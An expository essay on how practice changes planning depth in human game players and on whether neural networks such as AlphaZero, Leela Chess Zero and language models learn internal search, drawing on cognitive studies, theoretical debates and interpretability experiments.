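Clocks show how long people think but leave open what they do with the time. The most detailed evidence on that comes from a game simple enough for researchers to model each decision. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used an extension of tic-tac-toe on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to get four in a row, in any direction, wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so players can't memorise it. (Researchers have since given the same game to language models.)

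The model combines a quick heuristic with a search. The heuristic counts five features of a position: closeness to the centre, two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces on the same line, three in a row and four in a row. Each feature has a weight, and the value of a position is roughly

value = Σ (weight × own count) − Σ (weight × opponent's count) + random noise

A scaling factor adjusts the weights according to whose turn it is, because a player with three in a row can win immediately on their own turn but may be blocked if the opponent moves first.

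To choose a move, the model goes through these steps:

1. It randomly drops some features from the evaluation, each with the same probability. This represents a lapse of attention, such as failing to notice three pieces in a row in one corner.
2. It evaluates the position after each legal move and discards every move that falls too far behind the best.
3. It follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides to its end and adds the possible next moves there, discarding the weak ones again.
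4. It passes the new values back up the tree, assuming that each player will choose what is best for himself.
5. After each round it either stops, with a fixed probability, or returns to step 3. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest value.

For example, suppose Black has two candidate moves with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model explores the first and finds three replies for White, which leave positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to Black. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the value of Black's first move falls from 2.3 to 0.3. The second move now looks better, so the model explores it next. The model keeps returning to whichever line looks most promising, rather than examining the whole tree to a uniform depth.

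Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted ten numbers to each player's moves, including the weights, the probability of dropping a feature and the probability of stopping. From these they calculated planning depth, the length of the best line in the model's tree when the search stops. They averaged it over the same 5,482 positions for every player, so the estimate doesn't depend on which positions a player faced.

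Fitted depth is largely a measure of how much the model searches. It depends mostly on the probability of stopping and only slightly on how readily the model discards moves. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of stopping after each round searches for 100 rounds on average, while one with a 1 in 50 chance searches for 50. If fitted depth rises with practice, the model that best fits the player is doing more search overall, as well as following longer lines.

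### Checking the model against behaviour

A model can fit people's choices without resembling how they think, so the researchers tested theirs in several ways. In games between 40 people, it predicted 40.8% of the moves held back from the fitting, on a board where a player often has dozens of squares to choose from. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that it needed the features, the search and the lapses of attention. In some positions, a version without search rated a losing move highest, while the full model found a draw that depended on a forced sequence of ten moves.

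The model also carried over to other tasks, though less well. Fitted to a person's games, it predicted 58.6% of that person's choices between two moves, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had selected difficult choices for this test. Thirty people who knew the game watched short sequences of moves and tried to tell human players from the model, but were right only 55.4% of the time.

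Response times and eye movements provide more direct evidence of search, because the researchers hadn't used them to fit the model. People tended to take longer over moves for which the model built larger search trees (average correlation 0.35). In a separate experiment, the squares that ten players looked at tended to match those the model visited during its search (average correlation 0.54). The match was strongest for the nearest moves but extended to squares as far as seven moves into the model's best line. A player who only recognised a good square and moved there would have little reason to look at squares that wouldn't be used until much later.

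These correlations leave much of the behaviour unexplained, and a player might look at a square for other reasons, such as its closeness to an existing threat. But the correlations make it more likely that people build something like the model's tree, and that the depth estimates do more than summarise their choices.

### What changed with practice

Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions, for about three and a half hours altogether. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points between the first session and the last. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and subtract 6.6 for a slight decline in heuristic quality, which measures how well the feature weights match the true values of positions. About 15 points remain unassigned, and the estimate of the total is uncertain by 26. Planning depth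 rose by about a quarter of a ply per session. The players also moved slightly faster in later sessions, so longer thinking time doesn't explain the deeper planning.

The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory. The researchers studied 1,000 random users of a public mobile app version of the game who had played at least 100 games. Planning depth rose by a little under one ply between their first 20 games and their last 20. Heuristic quality also improved in this group, but it started lower than in the laboratory, where people seem to have had sensible ideas about the features from the beginning.

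In a third experiment, thirty people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. The fitted depth rose with the time limit, as it should if depth measures how much people compute, but people didn't play any better with more time. According to the model, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit of searching further.

| | Five laboratory sessions | 100 games on the app | More time per move |
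|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Planning depth | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Features overlooked | Fell | Fell | Rose |
| Heuristic quality | Fell slightly | Rose | No clear change |

The time-limit result is hard to interpret. It is unclear why people would overlook more when they have longer to look, and this explanation comes from the same model whose depth estimates the experiment was meant to check. The result does show that deeper search alone doesn't guarantee better play.

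In the fitted model, laboratory players with higher ratings tended to plan more deeply and overlook fewer features. These relationships held in all 22 versions of the model that allowed the comparison, so they don't depend on one way of representing search.

### Recognition as a support for search

The largest part of the improvement came from noticing what was on the board, which seems more like recognition than calculation. Van Opheusden and colleagues studied this with the memory task from chess research. Nineteen people who had finished the five sessions and nineteen who had never played saw each position for ten seconds and then rebuilt it. The practised players were better at reproducing the features that the model uses. In one position with three pieces in a row along the bottom edge, 84% of them rebuilt the row correctly, compared with 42% of the newcomers.

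The researchers suggest that practice sharpens a player's perception of these features, so the player can evaluate each imagined position faster and look further ahead in the same time. They didn't test this directly by training recognition alone and then measuring planning depth, but it would explain why players planned deeper while taking less time.

Recognition theorists had proposed something similar much earlier. Gobet and Simon stated the idea in the title of their 1998 reply to Holding, *Pattern recognition makes search possible*. In 1997, Gobet had already built template theory into a computer model called SEARCH, described in *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*. In a version with 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's knowledge, 62% of the moves searched come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general heuristics.

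In template theory, knowledge can either deepen search or cut it short. When Gobet ran SEARCH, the deepening effect was stronger and average depth rose with skill, so the finding that four-in-a-row players searched deeper as they improved doesn't count against recognition theories. Gobet and Waters (2023) accept this finding in *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the four-in-a-row study, while describing the game as relatively simple.

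Part of the old dispute disappears once we consider how players use the time that better recognition saves. They could move sooner, which would reduce search, or examine more positions, which would increase it. The four-in-a-row players did some of each, moving a little faster while still planning deeper.

### How far to trust the depth estimates

For most players, the fitted planning depth is between 4 and 6 plies, deeper than the players reported and than some earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against reading this depth as the length of a definite plan. The model adds noise to every evaluation, and the noise builds up along a line of moves, so the first few moves are fairly concrete and the later ones are vague.

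The model's stopping rule is also unrealistic. It stops at random and often keeps searching after its choice is settled, whereas people tend to stop once more thought is unlikely to change their decision. Giving the model a similar rule lowered its depth estimates. Researchers can't tell exactly when a player stops searching from choices alone, so the absolute depths remain uncertain. Estimated depth still rose with skill under a range of stopping rules, and this increase is much better supported than any particular depth.

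People might also use features that the model lacks. A player who learned to recognise a useful shape of three pieces could choose better moves without looking further ahead, but his estimated planning depth might still increase. The researchers found that they could distinguish depth from the weights of features already in the model, but they accept that they can't rule out features nobody has thought of.

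The most important limit on comparison with chess masters is the amount of practice. Someone who has played four-in-a-row for a few hours is still a beginner, and even 100 games on an app are far less practice than a chess career. The game also has few hidden patterns to learn, whereas Van Opheusden and colleagues expect experts in chess or Go to gain from knowledge of subtler features as well as from better search and attention. If search rises with practice and falls only near the top, as Gobet suggested for chess, a study of the first few hours would show only the rise.

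### Before the first game

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied an even earlier stage. They described 121 simple board games, nearly all unfamiliar, to more than 1,000 people. Some judged whether a game would be fair or fun before playing it. Others chose moves in their first game or predicted the moves of other beginners.

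The model of a beginner looks only one move (one ply) ahead. It scores every available move by how far it advances the player's own goal and blocks the opponent's, then chooses at random, favoring higher scores. To estimate whether a game is fair, it simulates about six games against itself this way and counts who wins. These games may run to the end, but the model never goes back to compare alternative continuations.

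The one-step model explained 81% of the variation between games in 238 people's judgements about who would win. Judgements from one half of the participants explained 82% of the variation in those from the other half, so the model captured almost all the variation that the two halves shared. A version based on the earlier four-in-a-row work, with a search about five plies deep and a more sophisticated heuristic, explained only 65% and evaluated about 500 times as many positions. The one-step model's choices also generally matched how beginners played.

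Together with the four-in-a-row results, this suggests that people search very shallowly at first and more deeply over their first hours of practice. No single experiment has followed people through that whole progression. The newcomers and the practised players were different people, and the two research groups used different models. Even so, these early stages of learning don't fit the usual picture, in which beginners calculate laboriously and experts simply see the move.

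## Theoretical reasons for training to replace search or to build it

People come to search more over their first hours with a new game. Theorists disagree about whether training has the same effect on a neural network. Some expect training to produce search, because a short search procedure can replace many memorised moves. Others expect it not to, because comparing options takes computation that a good policy could use better.

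### A short program in place of a long policy

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument for search with a network that has to output a path through a maze. The network could store the path turn by turn, but for a long and complicated maze, that description would be much longer than a general procedure for finding paths through mazes. So if training favours short descriptions, training on a single maze might produce a network that can solve any maze. In this sense, a search procedure is a compressed version of the policy it produces.

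They also argue from variety. Suppose an environment contains N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies a total amount of optimization P, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Building a search procedure of strength x into the network uses up f(x) of that total, and training has to divide the rest among the N situations. The search procedure can apply its full strength to whichever situation comes up. Each situation therefore receives

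(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should arrive at the x that makes this sum largest. To take some invented numbers, let P be 1,000 and let a procedure of strength 10 cost 200 to build. With 10 situations, each receives 100 without search and 80 + 10 = 90 with it, so search is a waste. With 100 situations, each receives 10 without search and 8 + 10 = 18 with it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For chess, the most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. A rule such as "don't leave the queen undefended" helps in millions of positions, so the effective N is far smaller than the number of positions.

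The same paper describes pressures against search. If training penalises running time, it should favour heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent may also fail to find a search procedure, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search procedure may be no better than none.

### The cost of candidates under a fixed budget

Vendrov's reply, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, focuses on running time, which can't be judged from a program's length. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and Vendrov suspects that this habit makes search seem a more natural solution than it is. He pictures a network as a computation with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent instead adjusts the network's settings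 to get the best approximate answer within those limits.

If a network has a fixed amount of computation and evaluates ten moves separately, it can use only a tenth of that computation on each. It therefore judges them more crudely than a network that uses the same total on one careful reading of the position. For this reason, Vendrov expects training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics than a search.

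He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as solving randomly generated mazes. No heuristic offers a shortcut there, so search is at little or no disadvantage, and even a weak preference for simplicity could be enough for training to produce it. The string-scrambling game with SHA-256 is an extreme case. At the other extreme, Hubinger and colleagues agree that a network doesn't need search for tic-tac-toe, where simple rules give perfect play. The two sides disagree mainly about tasks like chess, which have many patterns to learn and also an endless supply of new positions.

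### Wentworth's answer and the two meanings of "search"

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, replied that search, in the broad sense of a general method for turning goals into plans, needn't involve listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. The critics had pictured that procedure, which is indeed wasteful. His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Her calendar is nearly full, so she looks for a free slot first. There are shops everywhere, so she can choose one later. Frozen food has to go straight home, so the slot should be late in the day. She has compared hardly any complete plans, yet she could plan a dental appointment the same way.

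Wentworth gives two reasons to expect training to build a search procedure. First, a system can generate heuristics by a general method instead of learning a separate set for every goal. The best understood method is problem relaxation, in which the system ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which suggests which corridors to try first. Second, these heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most road trips, wherever they start and end.

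His other reason is that search is recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can use the same procedure to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. One procedure that accepts any start and end takes less space than many specialised ones.

Vendrov found the point about heuristics strong, and said in a comment that it made him considerably more likely to expect search inside networks. He accepted the point about recursion only for recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, can't send a subproblem back through its own layers during a forward pass. And he still rejected the compression argument. If training really favoured short descriptions, he reasoned, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 or 100, but in practice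 they managed about two before performance collapsed. (Another commenter thought that being able to discard half of the parameters was already a lot.)

Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as search. With experience, the shopper will do even less search in the narrow sense, because she will know which slot and which shop to try first, but she will have become better at search in Wentworth's sense. Vendrov and Wentworth could both be right about the same network, because Vendrov's complaint about wasted computation has little force against a procedure that seldom lists candidates, and Wentworth's arguments give no reason to expect long lists of candidates inside a network.

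Some narrow search probably remains even in Wentworth's account. One commenter objected that someone still has to find the free slot or the open shop, which usually means going through the possibilities. Wentworth replied that this is fine for small problems, since trying things out becomes hopeless only in large spaces. So a capable planner might run many tiny searches, each over a different subproblem, and a tool built to find one big list of candidate actions could miss them all.

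The choice of words can't settle whether a given network contains a part that accepts different goals and returns suitable plans. Researchers could test this by altering the network's internal representation of its goal and checking whether its plans change to match.

### How AlphaZero turns search into policy

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a well-known system in which programmers deliberately train a policy to reproduce the results of a search. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p for every move and a forecast v of the result. A tree search written by the programmers then simulates many continuations. At each point, it favors moves that it has rarely tried, to which the network gave a high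 probability, and that have led to promising positions so far. When the search stops, the share of simulations that began with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

where z is the actual result of the game. The first term shrinks as the forecast improves. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search.

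Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Out of 100 simulations, the search spends 20 on the first move, 70 on the second and 10 on the third, because the second led to better positions. The target is therefore 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With the old probabilities, the second term is 1.14, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the target exactly. After enough training, the network immediately favours a move that it previously needed search to find, which is a simple case of amortization.

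Training a policy on search results doesn't remove the search. The programmers decide how many simulations to run, and that number doesn't fall as the policy improves. Each search starts from better guesses, improves on them, and supplies the next training target. AlphaZero did need far fewer nodes than its rivals. It examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined 70 million, and it won their 100-game match without losing a game. But it also gained more than Stockfish did from extra thinking time, because a good policy made each node more useful, so search was still worthwhile.

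The training target also doesn't determine how the network arrives at its probabilities. The network could match the search by recognising patterns or by looking ahead within its own layers, a possibility that experiments on Leela Chess Zero have since investigated. In the discussion below his post, Vendrov guessed that AlphaZero's policy network doesn't search when it runs on its own, though he was less sure of this than of other cases. He added that because the network learned to imitate a searcher, it might go wrong in new situations in the same ways a searcher would.

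A system can also amortize search without having a tree to imitate. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained networks to satisfy a simple rule, given here without its discount factor:

value of a position = the largest, over all moves, of (reward − value of the next position)

The minus sign is there because the next position is valued from the opponent's point of view. Each round of training uses a search of only one ply. Positions where the player can win at once get the right value first, then the positions just before those, and so on backwards. If the rule held exactly at every position, a player who looked one ply ahead would play perfectly, because the values would already include everything a deep search could find.

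Boige and colleagues matched one-ply players of this kind against their own version of AlphaZero, which ran 512 simulations a move. On a scale from −1 to 1, the one-ply player scored −0.09 at Connect Four, using at most 7 network evaluations a move. It scored 0.38, using at most 49, at Hex on a 7 by 7 board, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. In Othello and in Go on a 9 by 9 board, the one-ply players were weaker than a program that ran 200 simulations, but their learned values made that program stronger when added to its search. Training therefore replaced nearly all of the deep search in the small games but only some of it in the larger ones, where the rest remained useful.

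### Memory in a race with calculation

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) proposes a comparable theory about people, in which a task becomes automatic when a person stops computing the answer and starts remembering it. A child who doesn't know 4 + 3 counts it out, and each time she does, she stores a separate memory of the problem and its answer. When she next sees the problem, she starts counting and retrieving all of these memories at the same time, and she gives whichever answer comes first. Counting doesn't get faster, but as the memories accumulate, she is more likely to retrieve one quickly.

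The race yields a definite curve for response time:

time = a + b × N^(−c)

where N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time possible, b is the amount of improvement available and c is the rate of learning. Most of the gain comes early. In Logan's simulations, which combined faster and slower versions of both processes, calculation won only 21% of the races by the 16th encounter with an item and 16% by the 32nd.

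Calculation itself never changes in this theory. An adult can still add by counting, and has to use some such method for a sum she doesn't know. Logan therefore predicts that skill should transfer poorly to new items, and he cites evidence that it does. AlphaZero's policy, by contrast, gives sensible probabilities in positions it wasn't trained on. A network can store regularities as well as answers, so amortization can apply to far more cases in a network than in Logan's theory.

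Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, accepted the shift from calculation to memory but rejected Logan's idea that the two race. His participants practised an invented operation. To work out 4 # 17, they subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added that to 17 to get 31. By about the 60th exposure to each problem, they had switched to memory completely. Their times across all of practice didn't follow a single curve of Logan's kind, but when Rickard separated the calculated trials from the remembered ones, each set did. He concluded that people carry out one strategy at a time.

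Neither theory is about neural networks, but they suggest different things a researcher might find inside one. If calculation keeps running but finishes too late to determine the answer, a probe could detect search in a highly practised network, while activation patching would show that the network's answers no longer depend on it. If only one strategy runs at a time, the same probe would find no search on familiar problems, but the network might still be able to search on others.

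### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search could be replaced by more training. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saving copies at many stages of training. On the largest board, he had a selection of these copies play with search trees of between 1 and 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until its tree was down to a single node.

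Jones had expected that improving an agent's play would take much less compute during play than during training, and was surprised that training could replace search so easily. He explains the difference by noting that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. But an agent is trained once and has to search at every move, so training becomes a better use of compute the more games the agent is going to play.

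This is the clearest measurement of competence taking the place of search, but it holds playing strength constant. Jones also found that larger trees could substantially improve the same trained agent. Someone who wanted the strongest possible player, rather than one that reached a given strength with the least compute, would have reason to increase both training and search until play was close to perfect. This is achievable on a 9 by 9 board, where the best agents matched a program that plays perfectly. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but this doesn't establish that training and search trade off at the same rate in those games.

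Jones also found that an agent with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. The same odds arise in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Jones doesn't claim that Hex works this way, and treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games, but drawing numbers is still a convenient way to think about search.

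### How many candidates are worth considering

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers aren't measurements of anything. A system has to choose an action. It draws n candidates whose quality varies at random around an average, following a normal distribution with spread s, and it takes the best. Producing and evaluating each candidate costs c, including the first, since the system has to do something. Compared with the average candidate, its expected gain is

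s × m(n) − c × n

where m(n) is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(n) | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.35 |

The second candidate adds 0.56, the third 0.29 and the fourth 0.18. For a beginner with s = 1 and c = 0.2, a fourth candidate would add less than c, so the beginner should stop at 3, for a gain of 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25.

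Now suppose training improves the system's policy, so that its candidates are better on average and differ less from one another. The higher average doesn't affect how many candidates the system should consider, but the smaller spread does. If the spread falls to 0.5, each additional candidate adds half as much. The second adds 0.28 and the third adds too little to justify considering it, so the best number falls to 2.

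Suppose training also reduces the effort of evaluation, as practice may have done for the four-in-a-row players. If c falls to 0.05 while s stays at 0.5, the best number rises to 6.

| | Spread s | Cost c | Best number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Better policy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Better policy and cheaper evaluation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 6 |
| The same skilled system on a harder problem | 1 | 0.05 | 10 |

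The best number depends only on the ratio of c to s. Competence reduces search when it narrows the choice faster than it reduces the effort of looking, and increases search when the effort falls faster. Knowing that a system has become more competent isn't enough to predict which will happen.

The model favors search by assuming that a system must evaluate even its first idea. If the system in the second row could act on that idea unevaluated and without penalty, it would do best not to search, since considering two candidates yields 0.28 − 0.4 = −0.12. The model also treats candidates as independent draws, but a good policy puts its best guess first, so later candidates are worth less than they are in the model. Finally, the model covers only breadth, so a system could fit it perfectly while following each candidate deeper and deeper.

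### The limit on steps in a row

Searching deeply is harder for a network than searching broadly. A network can evaluate many moves in parallel in the same layers. But to evaluate the reply to a move, it generally needs to have first worked out the position after that move, and a single forward pass can only do a limited number of calculations in sequence.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this limit. They break a network's computation into operations with at most two inputs and count the operations in the longest chain. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. A tiny network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's openly available language models, they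 calculate a depth of at most 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to that bound.

Most of the steps in a depth of 11,662 go into adding up long lists of numbers, so the figure doesn't mean the model could look thousands of plies ahead. It is useful for comparing architectures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it opaque serial depth because the count restarts whenever the model produces something people can read, such as a word of its reasoning trace. In a standard language model, any chain of thought longer than this depth has to pass through the text.

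Complexity theory supports this picture. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers with a constant number of layers and constant numerical precision can solve only a restricted class of highly parallel problems in a single pass. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. According to *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), similar limits apply to several other architectures. Shallow circuits probably can't solve planning problems in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result to this effect for planning in uncertain environments, based on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. But these theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't determine how many plies a particular network can look ahead in a particular game.

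Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured something closer to that. Their models read a list of connections that form a star, with several equally long paths from a centre. Given the node at the end of one path, a model had to name the first node on that path without writing any reasoning. The paths look alike near the centre, so a model can do better than guessing only by tracing the connections. Each model the researchers trained saw problems of only one length.

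A small transformer trained from scratch learned to trace up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both vastly larger, reached five after further training. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only by showing it examples, reached seven. A model "reached" a length if it did reliably better than chance for at least one number of paths. Greater size did much more to help models handle additional paths than to help them handle longer ones.

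The number of layers can't fully explain why the small transformer failed to learn longer problems, since adding layers didn't help. Models trained on five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight steps, which they never learned to do by training on those directly. In earlier work, small transformers trained on a mix of short and long problems managed at least 15 steps. The main obstacle seems to be discovering the procedure during training. A network that has learned two-thirds of it still outputs the wrong node, so training doesn't reward the part it has right. This is the difficulty with reachability that Hubinger and colleagues described.

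The task also tests lookahead more than search in the narrow sense. The small transformer's attention concentrated on the connections between the end node and the centre, which suggests that the model worked backwards. Working backwards leaves only one path to follow, so there are no candidates to compare. Training apparently produced a method that avoids most of the branching, even though the task was designed to require planning.

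Changes in architecture could relax the limit on serial steps. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that depth in openly available models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, multiplies its depth by the number of loops. A model that feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing words can multiply its depth by the number of times it does so. Estimates of depth can depend on whether people can read a model's intermediate states. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that revises a block of text over as many as 48 steps. The estimated limit on its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable standard model if people can't read those states, and only 1.1 times if they can.

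OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. They also mention reports that Astra may be a looped transformer. Looping would let a network reuse the same layers on a subproblem, which was Vendrov's condition for accepting Wentworth's argument from recursion.

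### What should happen when problems get harder

A child who has learned to solve a set of logic puzzles at a glance goes back to trial and error when the puzzles get harder. Several of these theories predict the same return to search for any learner capable of it. In Logan's theory, a new item has no stored answers, so the learner calculates again. In the model of candidates, a harder problem is one on which the policy's suggestions vary more in quality. If the skilled system's spread in quality returns to 1 while evaluation still takes little computation, the best number of candidates rises from 6 to 10, more than three times the beginner's number.

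If a hard problem needs more steps in a row than one forward pass allows, the network has to guess, rely on a heuristic, or continue the work beyond that pass. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out its steps, it solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. So recurrent networks should benefit from running for extra steps on hard problems, and language models should benefit from writing more. If capable systems instead kept improving on unfamiliar problems that offer few shortcuts, without using more steps or considering more candidates, that would be strong evidence that training replaces search.

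## Lookahead inside chess networks

A network that chooses a chess move in a single forward pass can't take extra steps in a hard position, and no outside program tries out moves for it. Networks still play very well under these limits.

### Strength without external search

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. To choose each move, a small program had the network evaluate the position after every legal move, then played the move with the best result. This is still a search in the narrow sense, one ply deep, although the program rather than the network compares the results.

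A policy network choosing moves by itself is a purer case. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project, trains such networks in the same way as AlphaZero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent Leela network, BT4, in games against an older one and against the network from 2024. The Leela networks played either the policy's top-ranked move or the move that led to the best-valued position.

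| Network | How it chose moves | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT4 | Policy, one evaluation | 2374 | 93.5% |
| BT4 | Value, one evaluation per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest | Value, one evaluation per legal move | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Older Leela network | Policy, one evaluation | 2096 | 82.1% |
| Older Leela network | Value, one evaluation per legal move | 2168 | 92.5% |

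BT4's policy outplayed the 2024 network using less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. But BT4 played even better when a program compared the positions one ply ahead, so its policy doesn't capture everything a very shallow search would add.

The word "grandmaster" probably overstates these results, and "master strength" is a safer description. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the network rated 2895 on Lichess scored only 2299 in a tournament between programs. Online ratings also run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at slow, classical time controls. Apart from online games against people, the only match on record is BT4's 5–0 win over a player rated just over 2100, reported by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

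Playing strength alone doesn't show how a network finds its moves. For example, a player can find a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, by working out that one of them will be captured. A network could instead learn to recognize the geometry of a fork and that forks tend to be good, without representing any later move.

BT4's mistakes are no easier to interpret. When Miłosz and colleagues tested its policy on forced checkmates, it solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates need more correct moves, but that explains little of the decline. If the network found every move as reliably as it does in a mate in two, it would still complete about 97% of mates in five. Lookahead that runs out after a few plies would produce this decline, but so would heuristics, since the start of a long mate looks less like a familiar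 pattern than the end does.

### Following one future move through the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the activations of an earlier Leela network, T82. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations on the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might also represent future moves on the squares those moves involve.

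They first needed positions where lookahead was likely, so they took 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line, and used a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters as a filter. They discarded a puzzle if this weak network gave any of the winning side's moves more than 10% probability. To ensure the line was clear, they also required T82 to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

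In the earlier example, a knight sacrifice on g6 forces Black to capture and lets a rook mate on h4. If T82 looks ahead here, activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece moves there until the third ply.

To test this by activation patching, the researchers needed a slightly altered version of each position. They generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They kept alterations that cut T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly affected the weak network, and chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. Such a change should affect a calculation of what happens next but mostly leave a shallow heuristic unaffected. They then patched one square in one layer at a time.

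They measured the damage by the fall in the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In early layers, the altered square mattered most, because the two inputs differed only there. In late layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, because the network reads its output from there. In between, the landing square of the third ply became unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect among the 61 other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

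A heuristic for rooks near exposed kings might also depend on h4, so Jenner and colleagues traced where the information went. A transformer's attention heads carry information between positions in its input, which here are squares. Each of T82's 360 heads has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information passes between them. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carried information from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's, which in the example means from h4 to g6. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting that single entry to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5, and a drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

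The researchers also found heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads could help to work out what a piece would do after arriving on a new square. To test this, the researchers used puzzles that continue beyond the third ply. They blocked information from leaving the third ply's landing square through the heads for the piece that had moved there, but left open the connection back to the square it came from so that the network could still represent the move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

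Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third ply from the activations, given the square where the first move lands. The probe predicts that later move's destination, then the square the piece comes from. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. So T82's activations contain information about the later move, and the patching and ablation results show that its choice of first move depends on activations tied to that later move. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of lookahead than the probe alone.

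### What the choice of puzzles leaves open

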